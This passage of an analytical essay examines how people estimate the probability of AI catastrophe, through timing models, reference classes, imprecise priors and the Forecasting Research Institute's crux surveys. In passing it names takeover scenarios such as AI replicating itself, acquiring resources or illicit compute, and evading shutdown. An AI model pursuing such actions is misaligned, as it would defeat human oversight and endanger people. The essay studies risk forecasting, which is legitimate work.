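|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | never |
| 10% | launch now | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
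| 50% | launch now | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

If research halves the risk every year, people whose estimates range from 20% to 99% should all want to wait between about two and a half and five years. In the model, it is best to wait until the risk falls to a fixed threshold, which is about 19% in the second row and 3.4% in the third. Doubling the starting risk only adds the time needed to halve it, which is 6.6 years in the second row and one year in the third. The speed of safety research can therefore matter more than the disputed probability. But this applies only to people who start above the threshold, so a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% would still launch immediately.

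The waiting times also depend on what Bostrom counts. He considers only people who already exist and leaves the effect on future generations for later work. If the risk is 50% and safety makes no progress, valuing each future year 3% less than the one before changes the advice from launching now to never launching. He also models catastrophe as sudden death for everyone, so the model doesn't cover cases where people survive but permanently lose control.

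A later version of the model does need a prior. It treats the initial risk as unknown and gives equal probability to seven values: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%. Their mean is 50%. Adding 0.1% and 0.01% to the list would lower the mean to 39%. Bostrom uses this prior to study safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. In one of the eight scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. Across all eight, testing sometimes leads to an earlier launch and sometimes to a later one.

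### The case against best guesses

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, argues that we often shouldn't reduce our beliefs to one number, even when we have to act. One of his examples is whether a pause in AI development would lower the risk of catastrophe. A pause could give safety research and governments more time, but it could also let less careful developers catch up. After studying the arguments, a person might be unable to say whether a pause is more likely to help than to harm, less likely, or equally likely. Someone who thought the two were equally likely should be swayed by the slightest new evidence, but DiGiovanni thinks such evidence often shouldn't sway a person who can't compare them. For example, that person would still be unable to compare them if an open letter for a pause grew from 34,000 signatures to 40,000.

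He rejects the suggestion to take the middle of the interval, because the middle depends on how someone built the model. In the earlier example with two steps, each between 10% and 90%, multiplying the midpoints gives 25%, while the midpoint of the possible products, which run from 1% to 81%, is 41%.

Critics reply that the best forecasters do much better than chance on hard political questions, and that rounding their answers would lose information. They prefer a precise estimate with a statement of how much it might change after further thought. DiGiovanni accepts that forecasters' numbers carry information in fields where we can check them. He doubts that their record shows how precise to be about a world after superintelligence, where nobody has checked a forecast. Another objection is that a precise guess may be arbitrary, but so is every alternative, including the ends of an interval.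 DiGiovanni grants that the ends are vague but thinks an interval is less arbitrary than a point.

DiGiovanni's more recent essays go further. They argue, according to PhilEvents' *CFP* for a competition on the Effective Altruism Forum, that our evidence about the long-run effects of our actions is too coarse to show which action does more good overall. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the competition drew 76 essays in August 2026 and that first prize went to Elliott Thornley for a challenge based on "third actions and mixed actions". One entry accepted imprecise beliefs but argued that we can still discard any action that is best under no member of the set, such as the fourth action in the takeoff example. DiGiovanni recommends choosing between the remaining actions on other grounds, such as a duty to end present wrongs.

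Clifton thinks few people would defend an estimate of the chance of rain to eight decimal places, so the question is how imprecise to be in a given case (*You probably already like imprecise probabilities*). Even a small difference can change which options are rejected. In the takeoff example, raising the lower probability of a fast takeoff from 9% to 11% would make the maximality rule reject doing nothing. Lowering the upper probability from 91% to 59% would make it reject full preparations.

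## Reference classes

A forecaster can try to avoid choosing scales by starting from how often similar things have happened before. If 12 of an insurer's last 1,000 comparable customers died within a year, the insurer can start from 1.2% for the next one. That figure is the same whether the insurer records age in years or in logarithms. The 1,000 customers are a reference class, and 1.2% is its base rate. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, found that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

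The difficulty is that every case belongs to many classes. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, give the example of a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout there. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% judging by all spectators, 10% judging by the Scouts and 33% judging by the Canadians. (With these exact numbers Alfred must have paid, because nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers unless one person is in both groups. If 20 spectators had paid, the puzzle would remain.)

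This is the reference class problem, and Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it also affects people who don't define probability as frequency. The principle of indifference has its own version of the problem, because which cases count as equally likely depends on how someone describes the possibilities. Devanesan (2023) similarly argues in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that calling a patient's risk a credence doesn't help a doctor decide which facts about the patient should determine it.

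Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when people make many predictions and can check them. Suppose two hospital models disagree about 1,000 patients. One gives each patient a 40% chance of readmission, and the other gives 20%. Those patients form a reference class, so the hospital can count how many return. If 300 do, both models were wrong about this group and the hospital can correct them. Repeating the process removes most large disagreements. But this method can't help with a single event, and nobody could use the outcome of an AI catastrophe to correct the next forecast.

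### Freitas-Groff's classes

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) is the most systematic attempt to find base rates for AI. It estimates the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction, and the share such AI would control of the resources otherwise available to people. The table gives the averages for the first fifty years.

| Reference class | Chance of extinction | Share under AI control |
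|---|---|---|
| Species much more capable than earlier ones | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | |
| Governments and corporations | | 20% |
| Past inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Defective products | 2.3% | |

Each average combines several estimates. For the first class, Freitas-Groff started with the 50% of megafauna (large animal) species that died out after humans arrived. He got 6.25% by dividing this by eight, the number of great ape species, because he knew of none except humans that had caused extinctions. Dividing by all 450 primate species gives 0.11%. He also included a projection that 16% of mammal species will be extinct within a century, and an estimate that each predatory mammal people introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

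AI might act much faster than a new species, so he considered two ways to convert evolutionary time into calendar time. If AI changes the world at the speed of a biological species, almost nothing happens in fifty years. If the pace depends on how much computation AI performs, fifty years is enough for the whole effect.

He counted past inventions that could have looked like a threat to humanity at the time. None caused extinction, so he estimated its probability using the Jeffreys prior for a record with no events. His results imply that he counted about 81 separate inventions, which gives 0.6%, or nine broad categories, which gives 5%. Grouping the same inventions into categories makes the estimate about eight times as high.

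The other classes are just as sensitive. Manufacturers recall about 8% of car models for a defect that could kill someone, but Freitas-Groff estimates that the chance of a given owner dying from such a defect is about 1 in 27 million. For AI systems so far, he extrapolates from a few fatal incidents to one that kills 8 billion people. A normal distribution gives a yearly chance of essentially zero, and a Pareto distribution, which makes extreme events much more likely, gives up to 1 in 10,000. Neither distribution fits the data, and he doesn't consider this class informative about extinction.

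Across all the classes, he puts the prior for extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The geometric mean of odds gives 0.03%, and the arithmetic mean gives 4%. For AI control of resources, the range is 5% to 60% and the mean is 16% to 26%. At least one of the inputs is wrong, because the 30.5% for AI systems so far is lower than all the figures it averages, which run from 52% to 69%. Correcting it would raise the arithmetic mean for control.

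### Why extinction comes out lower than control

An estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe depends partly on which past cases AI is compared to. Human extinction has never happened, but several inventions have transformed the world. Humans took over a large part of the Earth without wiping out most other species, and governments and corporations control a large share of the economy and have not killed everyone. Freitas-Groff was surprised by how large the gap was.

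"20% control" is an average share of resources, not a 20% chance of losing everything. The US government spends an amount equal to 44% of national income, but its citizens can vote it out. The share also depends on what we measure. Humans use about half of all land, but humans and their domesticated species make up only 0.016% of the weight of all living things, a share about 3,000 times smaller.

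Freitas-Groff suggests that the probability of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, lies between the extinction and control figures. The control figure is an upper limit if AI controls everything in any such catastrophe, because the average share under AI control then can't be lower than the probability of catastrophe. The probability could still be well below that limit, since AI could run much of the economy under human direction.

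He calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and says that choosing, defining and weighting the classes all required judgement. He gave the most weight to the class of more capable species, followed by known extinction threats. In the online discussion of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, he said that his final probabilities were all higher than these priors. He intended the priors as a starting point for people to adjust.

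### The same extinctions in other units

The megafauna figure depends heavily on the unit of counting. The losses in Freitas-Groff's data took place between about 38,050 and 2,050 BCE, a period of 36,000 years. If each species had the same constant risk throughout, a 50% loss implies a risk of about 1 in 52,000 a year, or 0.1% over fifty years. Humans seem to have wiped out a larger share of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly (62% to 80%), than in Eurasia and Africa (11% to 26%).

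| What we count | Rate |
|---|---|
| Megafauna species that encountered humans | 50% died out |
| Megafauna genera (groups of related species) | 67% died out |
| Regions where humans wiped out at least some megafauna | 100% |
| Regions where humans wiped out all megafauna | 0% |
| Loss per great ape species | 6.25% |
| Loss per primate species | 0.11% |
| Risk to one species in fifty years | 0.1% |

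The yearly figure is probably too low, because humans reached different continents at different times and the losses in each place took less than 36,000 years. Applying it to AI also assumes that AI acts at the speed of Stone Age hunters. The fifty-year risk would be 9% if AI acted 100 times as fast, and 62% if it acted 1,000 times as fast. Counting by years therefore makes the estimate depend on takeoff speed again.

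The choice between the first row and the great apes depends on what AI resembles. Humanity is one species facing a newcomer, which favours 50% if AI is to us as humans were to mammoths. Dividing by eight allows for the possibility that AI is more like a gorilla, which is cleverer than most animals but has wiped out none of them. Carlsmith makes this point with chimpanzees, which are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. However, Freitas-Groff is asking about AI that is already superhuman, and humans are the only apes whose abilities let them dominate the others. Dividing by eight therefore seems to me to give too much weight to apes that never posed the danger in question, and dividing by 450 even more so.

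### Which class people favour

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) uses the lifespans of species to estimate natural risks. The figure of about 1 in 13,000 by 2100 mentioned earlier comes from the lifespan of a typical mammal species. Other reference classes give different figures for the same period, such as about 1 in 2,700 from the lifespan of the Neanderthals and about 1 in 1.4 million from the frequency of mass extinctions. Ord uses these rates only for natural risks. They would apply to AI only if extinction were about equally hard whatever the cause, and Freitas-Groff thinks they are too low for AI because, unlike an asteroid, it could pursue goals.

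People who think fears about AI will pass often compare it with earlier technologies, as Cowen did with printing and fossil fuels. Freitas-Groff considers these technologies the most obvious reference class for AI. His estimates of 0.6% to 6.3% come almost entirely from the prior, since no earlier technology has caused human extinction. We could not have observed otherwise, because an extinction would have left no one to record it. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, call this effect an "anthropic shadow", which hides the most destructive kinds of events from the historical record.

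Bostrom favours the comparison with more capable species. In his best-known example, the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise also cited what humans did to other large mammals. This class can support a probability of 50% or more, but gorillas are still alive, so they are an example of lost control, not extinction.

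Cases of human societies displacing weaker ones would be another natural reference class. Freitas-Groff considered using a projection that 90% of minority languages will disappear, but left it out because much of that loss comes from assimilation. This is a good reason to exclude it from an estimate of extinction, but a weaker one if the estimate also covers permanent loss of control, because a people can survive and still lose the power to decide its own future.

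### The case against using any class

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), argue that none of these classes is good enough for governments to use. They place forecasts on a spectrum of difficulty. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. For car accidents, changing the dataset might move an estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to forecast, because a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. Extinction from AI is harder still, they argue, because animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

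A good theory can make up for a missing reference class. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that wiped out civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to wipe out civilisation. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory of AI, and they argue that a probability based on neither a reference class nor a theory is only a guess.

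They also doubt that a forecaster's record can show whose guess to trust. Imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives an answer below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with one common scoring rule and a trillion with another. So many are needed because few of the questions concern rare events. Now suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Probably none will happen, but if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that. So we can detect exaggerated fears of rare events, but only with many rare events to forecast, and it would still be unclear whether skill at forecasting them carries over to AI.

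Narayanan and Kapoor base their conclusion about policy on legitimacy as well as accuracy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess doesn't provide one. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk is negligible. They don't object to forecasting AI risk as research, or to companies using the results.

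### Replies

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind". No case has a uniquely correct class, so the poor fit of animal extinctions is a reason to give them less weight, but not obviously a reason to ignore them. Freitas-Groff accepts that opponents can play "reference class tennis", each choosing the class that suits them. He replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which class someone must rely on to reach a given number. For example, only one of his classes, the human effect on megafauna, gives a chance of extinction well above 50%.

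Probabilities can also be useful without a reference class, because people can check them for consistency. Suppose someone puts the probability of AI catastrophe at one in a million, but says that a major AI-enabled attack on the power grid would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. If they give such an attack a 1% chance, they contradict themselves, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times their original estimate. They would not have noticed this if they had only called the risk "negligible". Numbers therefore make disagreements and mistakes easier to find than words do, though consistent numbers can still be wrong.

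Policymakers still have to decide what to do if nobody states a probability. Suppose a safety rule costs 1 unit and removes a fifth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000. The rule is worth adopting if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.5%. A government that rejects the rule because its benefits are too small is acting as if the probability were lower. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase it. The reader also asks why policies should have to work if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

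These replies weaken the argument from legitimacy less than they weaken the argument from accuracy. A government could reject the safety rule as too restrictive without taking a view on the 0.5%. But that reason applies much less to measures that restrict nobody, such as funding research.

Another reader raises a problem that no choice of reference class solves. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human efforts to deflect the asteroid, and so provide a baseline for measuring what those efforts would achieve. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies make it more controllable partly because customers want that. Anyone forecasting AI catastrophe therefore has to assume something about what people will do, and it is unclear what "doing nothing" would mean.

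### Base rates and other methods

Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that estimate the chance of human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or similar disasters. About 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. The researchers also rated the methods by how well each uses the evidence (rigour), how well it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group can apply it, and how useful its results are.

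| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past frequencies and simple models | low | low | high | low |
| One person's judgement | low to medium | very low | high | low |
| Surveys of experts | medium | low | medium | low |
| Structured discussion among experts | medium to high | medium | low | medium |
| Networks of linked probabilities | medium to high | high | low | medium |
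| Adapted large scientific models | high | high | very low | high |

Beard and colleagues give past frequencies a low rating for rigour, even though these look objective. They cite two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic, which differed by more than seven orders of magnitude although both used the same simple model. They think such figures are most useful as priors to update with other evidence, and Freitas-Groff uses his figures this way too.

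For AI they recommended structured discussion, such as the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and revise. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a broadly similar exercise in 2023. It may have clarified why its two groups disagreed, but it didn't produce a number both could accept.

### Mixing several classes

Someone who can't choose between classes can average them. Giving the five extinction estimates in Freitas-Groff's table equal weight yields 2.6%. This protects against relying on one bad analogy, but the average depends on how the list divides the classes. Listing asteroids, supernovas, pandemics, nuclear war and supervolcanoes separately, each at 0.005%, would lower the average to 1.4%. Freitas-Groff reduces this problem by giving less weight to estimates that largely repeat each other, though this requires judging which ones do.

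How we count cases within a reference class can affect the estimate more than how much weight we give the class. If we use only two classes, more capable species and known extinction threats, raising the weight on more capable species from 50% to 90% raises the chance of extinction from 3.3% to 6.0%. If we instead keep the weights equal and replace the average for more capable species with a single way of counting, the chance is 25% if we count megafauna species that met humans, 3.1% if we count great ape species and 0.06% if we count primate species.

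The weights depend on which features of AI someone thinks will decide the outcome. If greater intelligence is what let humans displace other animals, megafauna deserve a lot of weight. If it matters more that people design AI, test it and can withdraw it from use, cars and medicines are a better guide. Past frequencies can't show which of these features matters more. Governments and corporations come closest to combining both, since people created them and they are arguably more capable than any individual. But they are made up of people, and Freitas-Groff uses them only to estimate control of resources, not the chance of extinction.

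## Whether evidence can override the choice of prior

People who start from different reference classes, scales or lists of outcomes can still end up agreeing if they learn enough. The usual Bayesian answer to worries about priors is that shared evidence eventually swamps them. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

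In the example about alignment research, two uniform priors gave roughly a 1% and a 99% chance that researchers run out of time. The odds are 1 to 99 and 99 to 1, which differ by a factor of 9,801 (99 × 99). Suppose two people start from these priors and see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 891 in favor of running out of time. The first person's probability rises to 90% and the second's to 99.999%. Their odds still differ by a factor of 9,801, because the evidence multiplies both by the same number, but they would now agree on most decisions. Ten independent findings, each twice as probable if researchers will run out of time as if they won't, would be more than enough, since their combined likelihood ratio is 1,024 (2^10).

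Swamping fails if the evidence is about equally probable under both hypotheses, or if people disagree about how probable it is under each. It also fails for anyone who gave the truth a probability of zero, or whose set of priors is so wide that it suffers from belief inertia. Robert Aumann proved that rational people who know each other's probabilities can't disagree, but his theorem doesn't help here because it assumes that they began with identical priors. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls this assumption problematic.

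The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise ended with median probabilities of 0.12% and 20%, which differ by a factor of about 208 in odds. Raising both above 90% would take evidence of danger with a likelihood ratio of about 7,500. Much weaker evidence of safety could nearly close the gap in percentage points. If it favoured safety by only 100 to 1, the concerned group's 20% would fall to 0.25%.

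### The case that evidence won't settle it

The February 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that the evidence we are likely to get can't override the choice of prior. Its author calls a probability canonical if it is "stable across reasonable scientific frameworks given the available evidence". The chance of a huge asteroid hitting Earth is canonical, because astronomers keep measuring orbits and every reasonable theory has to use the measurements.

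Suppose one theory predicts that AI will stay safe, and another predicts that it will kill everyone once it becomes capable enough. Both predict safe years until then, so each year without a catastrophe has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and barely changes the odds between the theories. The author calls this evidential screening.

If the evidence can't distinguish between the theories, the answer depends on their prior weights. A common way to set those weights is by description length, the number of bits in the shortest computer program that expresses a theory. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a theory that takes 10 bits more than its rival starts with odds of 1 to 1,024. But the length depends on the programming language, and a worldview can be compared to such a language. In one worldview, a deceptive AI that destroys humanity takes few words to describe, and a future in which institutions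 adapt and keep AI safe takes many more. In another, the safe future has the shorter description.

The paper's examples are Bostrom, who compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and Yudkowsky, who replied with a parody about an asteroid that supposedly brings immortality. These are only illustrations, since neither man has written his views as a program.

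The last step, updating on new events, can drive estimates further apart when people disagree about an event's likelihood ratio. Suppose a company releases a model that finds many unknown security flaws. One camp concludes that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it, and raises its estimate. The other expects the scare to bring regulation before anything worse happens, and lowers its estimate.

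The author models the distance between the camps as a random walk. Suppose they start 8 bits apart, about the distance between the institute's two groups, and each event moves them one bit closer or one bit further apart. On average, the camps need 10 events to agree if 10% of events widen the gap, 40 if 40% do, and 400 if 49% do. If more than half of events widen it, they may never agree. The author describes the waiting time as growing "superexponentially" near one half, but in this model it grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − 2q), where q is the share of events that widen the gap.

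### What the theorem proves and what it assumes

The essay's main theorem puts a minimum on the disagreement between two people who use different languages. Let h be the risk of catastrophe under the pessimistic theories and l the risk under the hopeful ones. One language favours the pessimistic theories by d bits, the other favours the hopeful ones by d bits, and the evidence can shift the odds by at most s bits. Apart from a small correction for other theories, the two overall probabilities then differ by at least

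(h − l) × (1 − 2/(1 + 2^(d − s)))

With invented values of h = 90%, l = 2% and d = 10, and evidence that can at most double or halve the odds (s = 1), the gap is at least 87.7 percentage points out of a possible 88. If s is also 10, no gap is guaranteed. By a companion result, the disagreement can't exceed the combined length of the two programs that translate each language into the other, so the author doesn't conclude that any probability is as good as any other.

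The answer therefore depends on the sizes of s and d, which the theorem doesn't establish. The author writes that evidential screening "proves" that data can't wash out the priors, but the essay's appendix presents screening as a definition, and the theorem applies only where that definition is met. The essay also assumes that two worldviews reverse which futures are simple.

Safe years count against some pessimistic theories. If one theory gives a 10% chance of catastrophe every year and another gives 0.1%, fifty safe years favour the second by about 185 to 1. Screening works only for a theory that places the danger above a level of capability that AI hasn't reached. Many people who worry about AI hold such a theory, so the assumption is realistic for now. But the paper's claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged is true only of a theory that predicts a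 thousand safe years.

The essay also argues that a loss of control is permanent only if people never recover, which no finite stretch of history can confirm. Any rule that sorts simulated futures into catastrophes and others has to stop checking at some point, so it will misclassify some. This is correct, but the error that the proof guarantees can be tiny, below 1 in 10^30 for a rule 100 bits long. The institute's definition of collapse, which requires a million years, also shows that a finite rule can be good enough for a forecast.

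Some disagreement about AI risk comes from definitions. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI risk debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts people's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Evidence about AI can correct a factual or causal premise, but it can't determine what should count as a catastrophe.

### Ordinary knowledge as evidence

In the comments, a reader imagined aliens whose planet has never been hit by a meteor. When they see one the size of the Moon heading towards them, they can use physics to predict what will happen. The reader thinks AI is similar, because arguments about it draw on how algorithms work, how governments behave and how economies grow, and we know a great deal about all of these. An ideal reasoner with unlimited patience could use that knowledge to overwhelm any prior, for instance by simulating a million civilisations that build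 superintelligence.

The author replied that the aliens know the mechanism, because they have watched gravity act on other objects, whereas people disagree about the mechanism in the case of AI. If a pessimistic and a hopeful theory both fit everything we know about algorithms and politics, that knowledge gives no reason to prefer either. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help, because a simulation needs the right laws to start from, and someone would still have to decide which simulated outcomes counted as catastrophes.

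This answer assumes that both theories already fit the evidence. A theory often fits awkward facts only after someone adds exceptions, which make it longer and so reduce its weight. Defenders of the counting argument about AI goals, for example, had to change what they counted because neural networks generalise. Everyday evidence does rule out some theories and reduce the weight of others in this way, so the reader seems right that s is larger than the essay suggests. But s is not guaranteed to be large enough, and people are not ideal reasoners.

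The author proposes that rival camps agree in advance on a precursor, an observable event that must come before a catastrophe, and on which way it would move their estimates. One suggested precursor is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing power on its own. Suppose the pessimistic theory gives such an event a 30% chance each year and the hopeful theory gives it 3%. Ten years without such an event would then favour the hopeful theory by 26 to 1, even though neither theory predicted a catastrophe in that time.

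### Questions that would change people's minds

The participants in the institute's 2023 exercise had already tried to find such questions, which they called cruxes. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how they and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to answer and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it happened. The table shows group medians for some of the events, all with a 2030 deadline. At the start, the two groups' median estimates of the probability of catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%.

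| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
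| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two incidents | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |

Different evidence would change each group's estimate. A theoretical solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's estimate by more than nine-tenths but leave the skeptics' unchanged. The skeptics wanted demonstrations of harm, or of the means to cause it. Among the questions due to be resolved by 2030, each group would learn most from finding out that people like themselves had changed their minds, but that leaves open what would persuade those people.

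Several popular topics made no difference to the median person in either group. These included US economic growth of 4% a year and a law requiring tests before companies release AI systems. Progress in AI may be a weak crux because the groups already agreed about much of it. Asked how likely AI is to outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, the skeptics said 90% and the concerned group said 88%. But the skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

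The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether evaluators such as METR would find that AI can replicate itself and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a concerned participant, "Yael", and a skeptic, "Blake".

| | Chance of the finding | Catastrophe now | If evaluators find it | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |

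The gap between them is 22.7 percentage points. It would grow to about 30 if evaluators made the finding. If they didn't, it would shrink to 19, mainly because Yael would worry less. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two people's chances of the finding into 22% and calculate an expected gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. But weighting the two gaps by 22% and 78% gives 21.7 points, a reduction of about 4.5%.

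That is very little for the best of so many questions, but the arithmetic of belief makes a large reduction hard to achieve. Yael's average estimate after learning the answer has to equal her estimate now:

0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%

By her own estimates, then, she expects no convergence. The expected reduction arises only because Blake thinks the finding less likely than she does. Similarly, someone who puts catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%. As the Forecasting Research Institute observes, if one question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the people involved would already disagree less. A surprising answer could therefore still move people a long way despite the 5% figure, and nobody asked how they would respond to several surprises together.

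The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. The events of spring 2023 may have moved them more than the skeptics did. Adversarial collaborations in other fields have had mixed results too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

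### Conditional trees

The institute also asked experts individually for warning signs. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, and then named events that would change the estimate. The tree branches where one event can lead to others. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters rated these quickly, and then they and eleven experts considered a smaller set in more depth.

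The researchers scored each question by how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction its answer was expected to remove. On this measure, the superforecasters found the new questions due by 2030 nine times as informative, on average, as popular questions about AI on forecasting sites. But the new questions were still not very informative. Both groups' top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. Its answer was expected to remove 3.6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty and 1.3% of the experts'. Most of the 3.6% came from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

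Some answers would move the two groups' estimates in opposite directions, as the essay on non-canonical probabilities would predict. If no well-aligned AI with general abilities exists by 2070, the experts would on average multiply their estimates by 1.5, and the superforecasters by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this to mean that no AI with general abilities existed, whether aligned or not. If specialists conclude that small groups will be able to make an extinction-level virus cheaply, the superforecasters would multiply their estimates by 1.9 and the experts by 0.8. Only five experts answered that question, so the experts' 0.8 could easily be due to chance.

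The finding about replication and shutdown comes closer to an agreed precursor, because it would have made most participants in the 2023 exercise more worried. But a few concerned participants said they would be reassured that evaluators had caught the danger in time. Before using the finding as a test, two camps would have to agree on whether it should raise or lower concern.

### The position in late 2026

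Most of the questions in both studies have deadlines in 2030 or later. Of the 75 in the conditional-trees study, only one was due in 2026 and four in 2027. The 2026 question resolves yes if at least two of three conditions are met: AI alone has written three review articles published in reasonably good journals, AI alone has written three apps in commercial use, and over 70% of leading mechanical engineers say in a survey that they couldn't do their current research without AI. People didn't consider this question in depth, so it would be a poor test of how much anyone's estimate should move. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the participants again as the later questions resolve.

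In an earlier sign of movement, the superforecasters' average probability of extinction rose from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in a follow-up survey in early 2024. Five of the seven who answered the second survey hadn't changed their estimates. One had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, either because of events or because they had thought through more scenarios. These two changes could raise the average to about 0.8% at most. The rest of the increase probably comes from the calculation, which averaged the probabilities of the scenarios and the risks within them separately, then multiplied the averages. This ignored how the two were related within each person's answers.

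Newer surveys don't show whether the same people have since changed their views. The institute's 2026 expert panel gave a median risk five times as high if AI progress to 2030 is rapid as if it is slow. Evidence about the pace of progress seemed to matter little in 2023, but the 2026 panel consisted of different people judging the risk of a different event.

Some forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament can already be checked. Rosenberg and colleagues recall that superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that had since occurred.

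If a rival view had given those results a 30% probability, the likelihood ratio between the views would be about 3. Even if we treated the results as direct evidence of catastrophe, they would raise the skeptics' probability from 0.12% to only about 0.37%. The results are weaker evidence than that, because a skeptic who already expects very capable AI by 2100 can accept that it will arrive sooner and still doubt that it will kill everyone.
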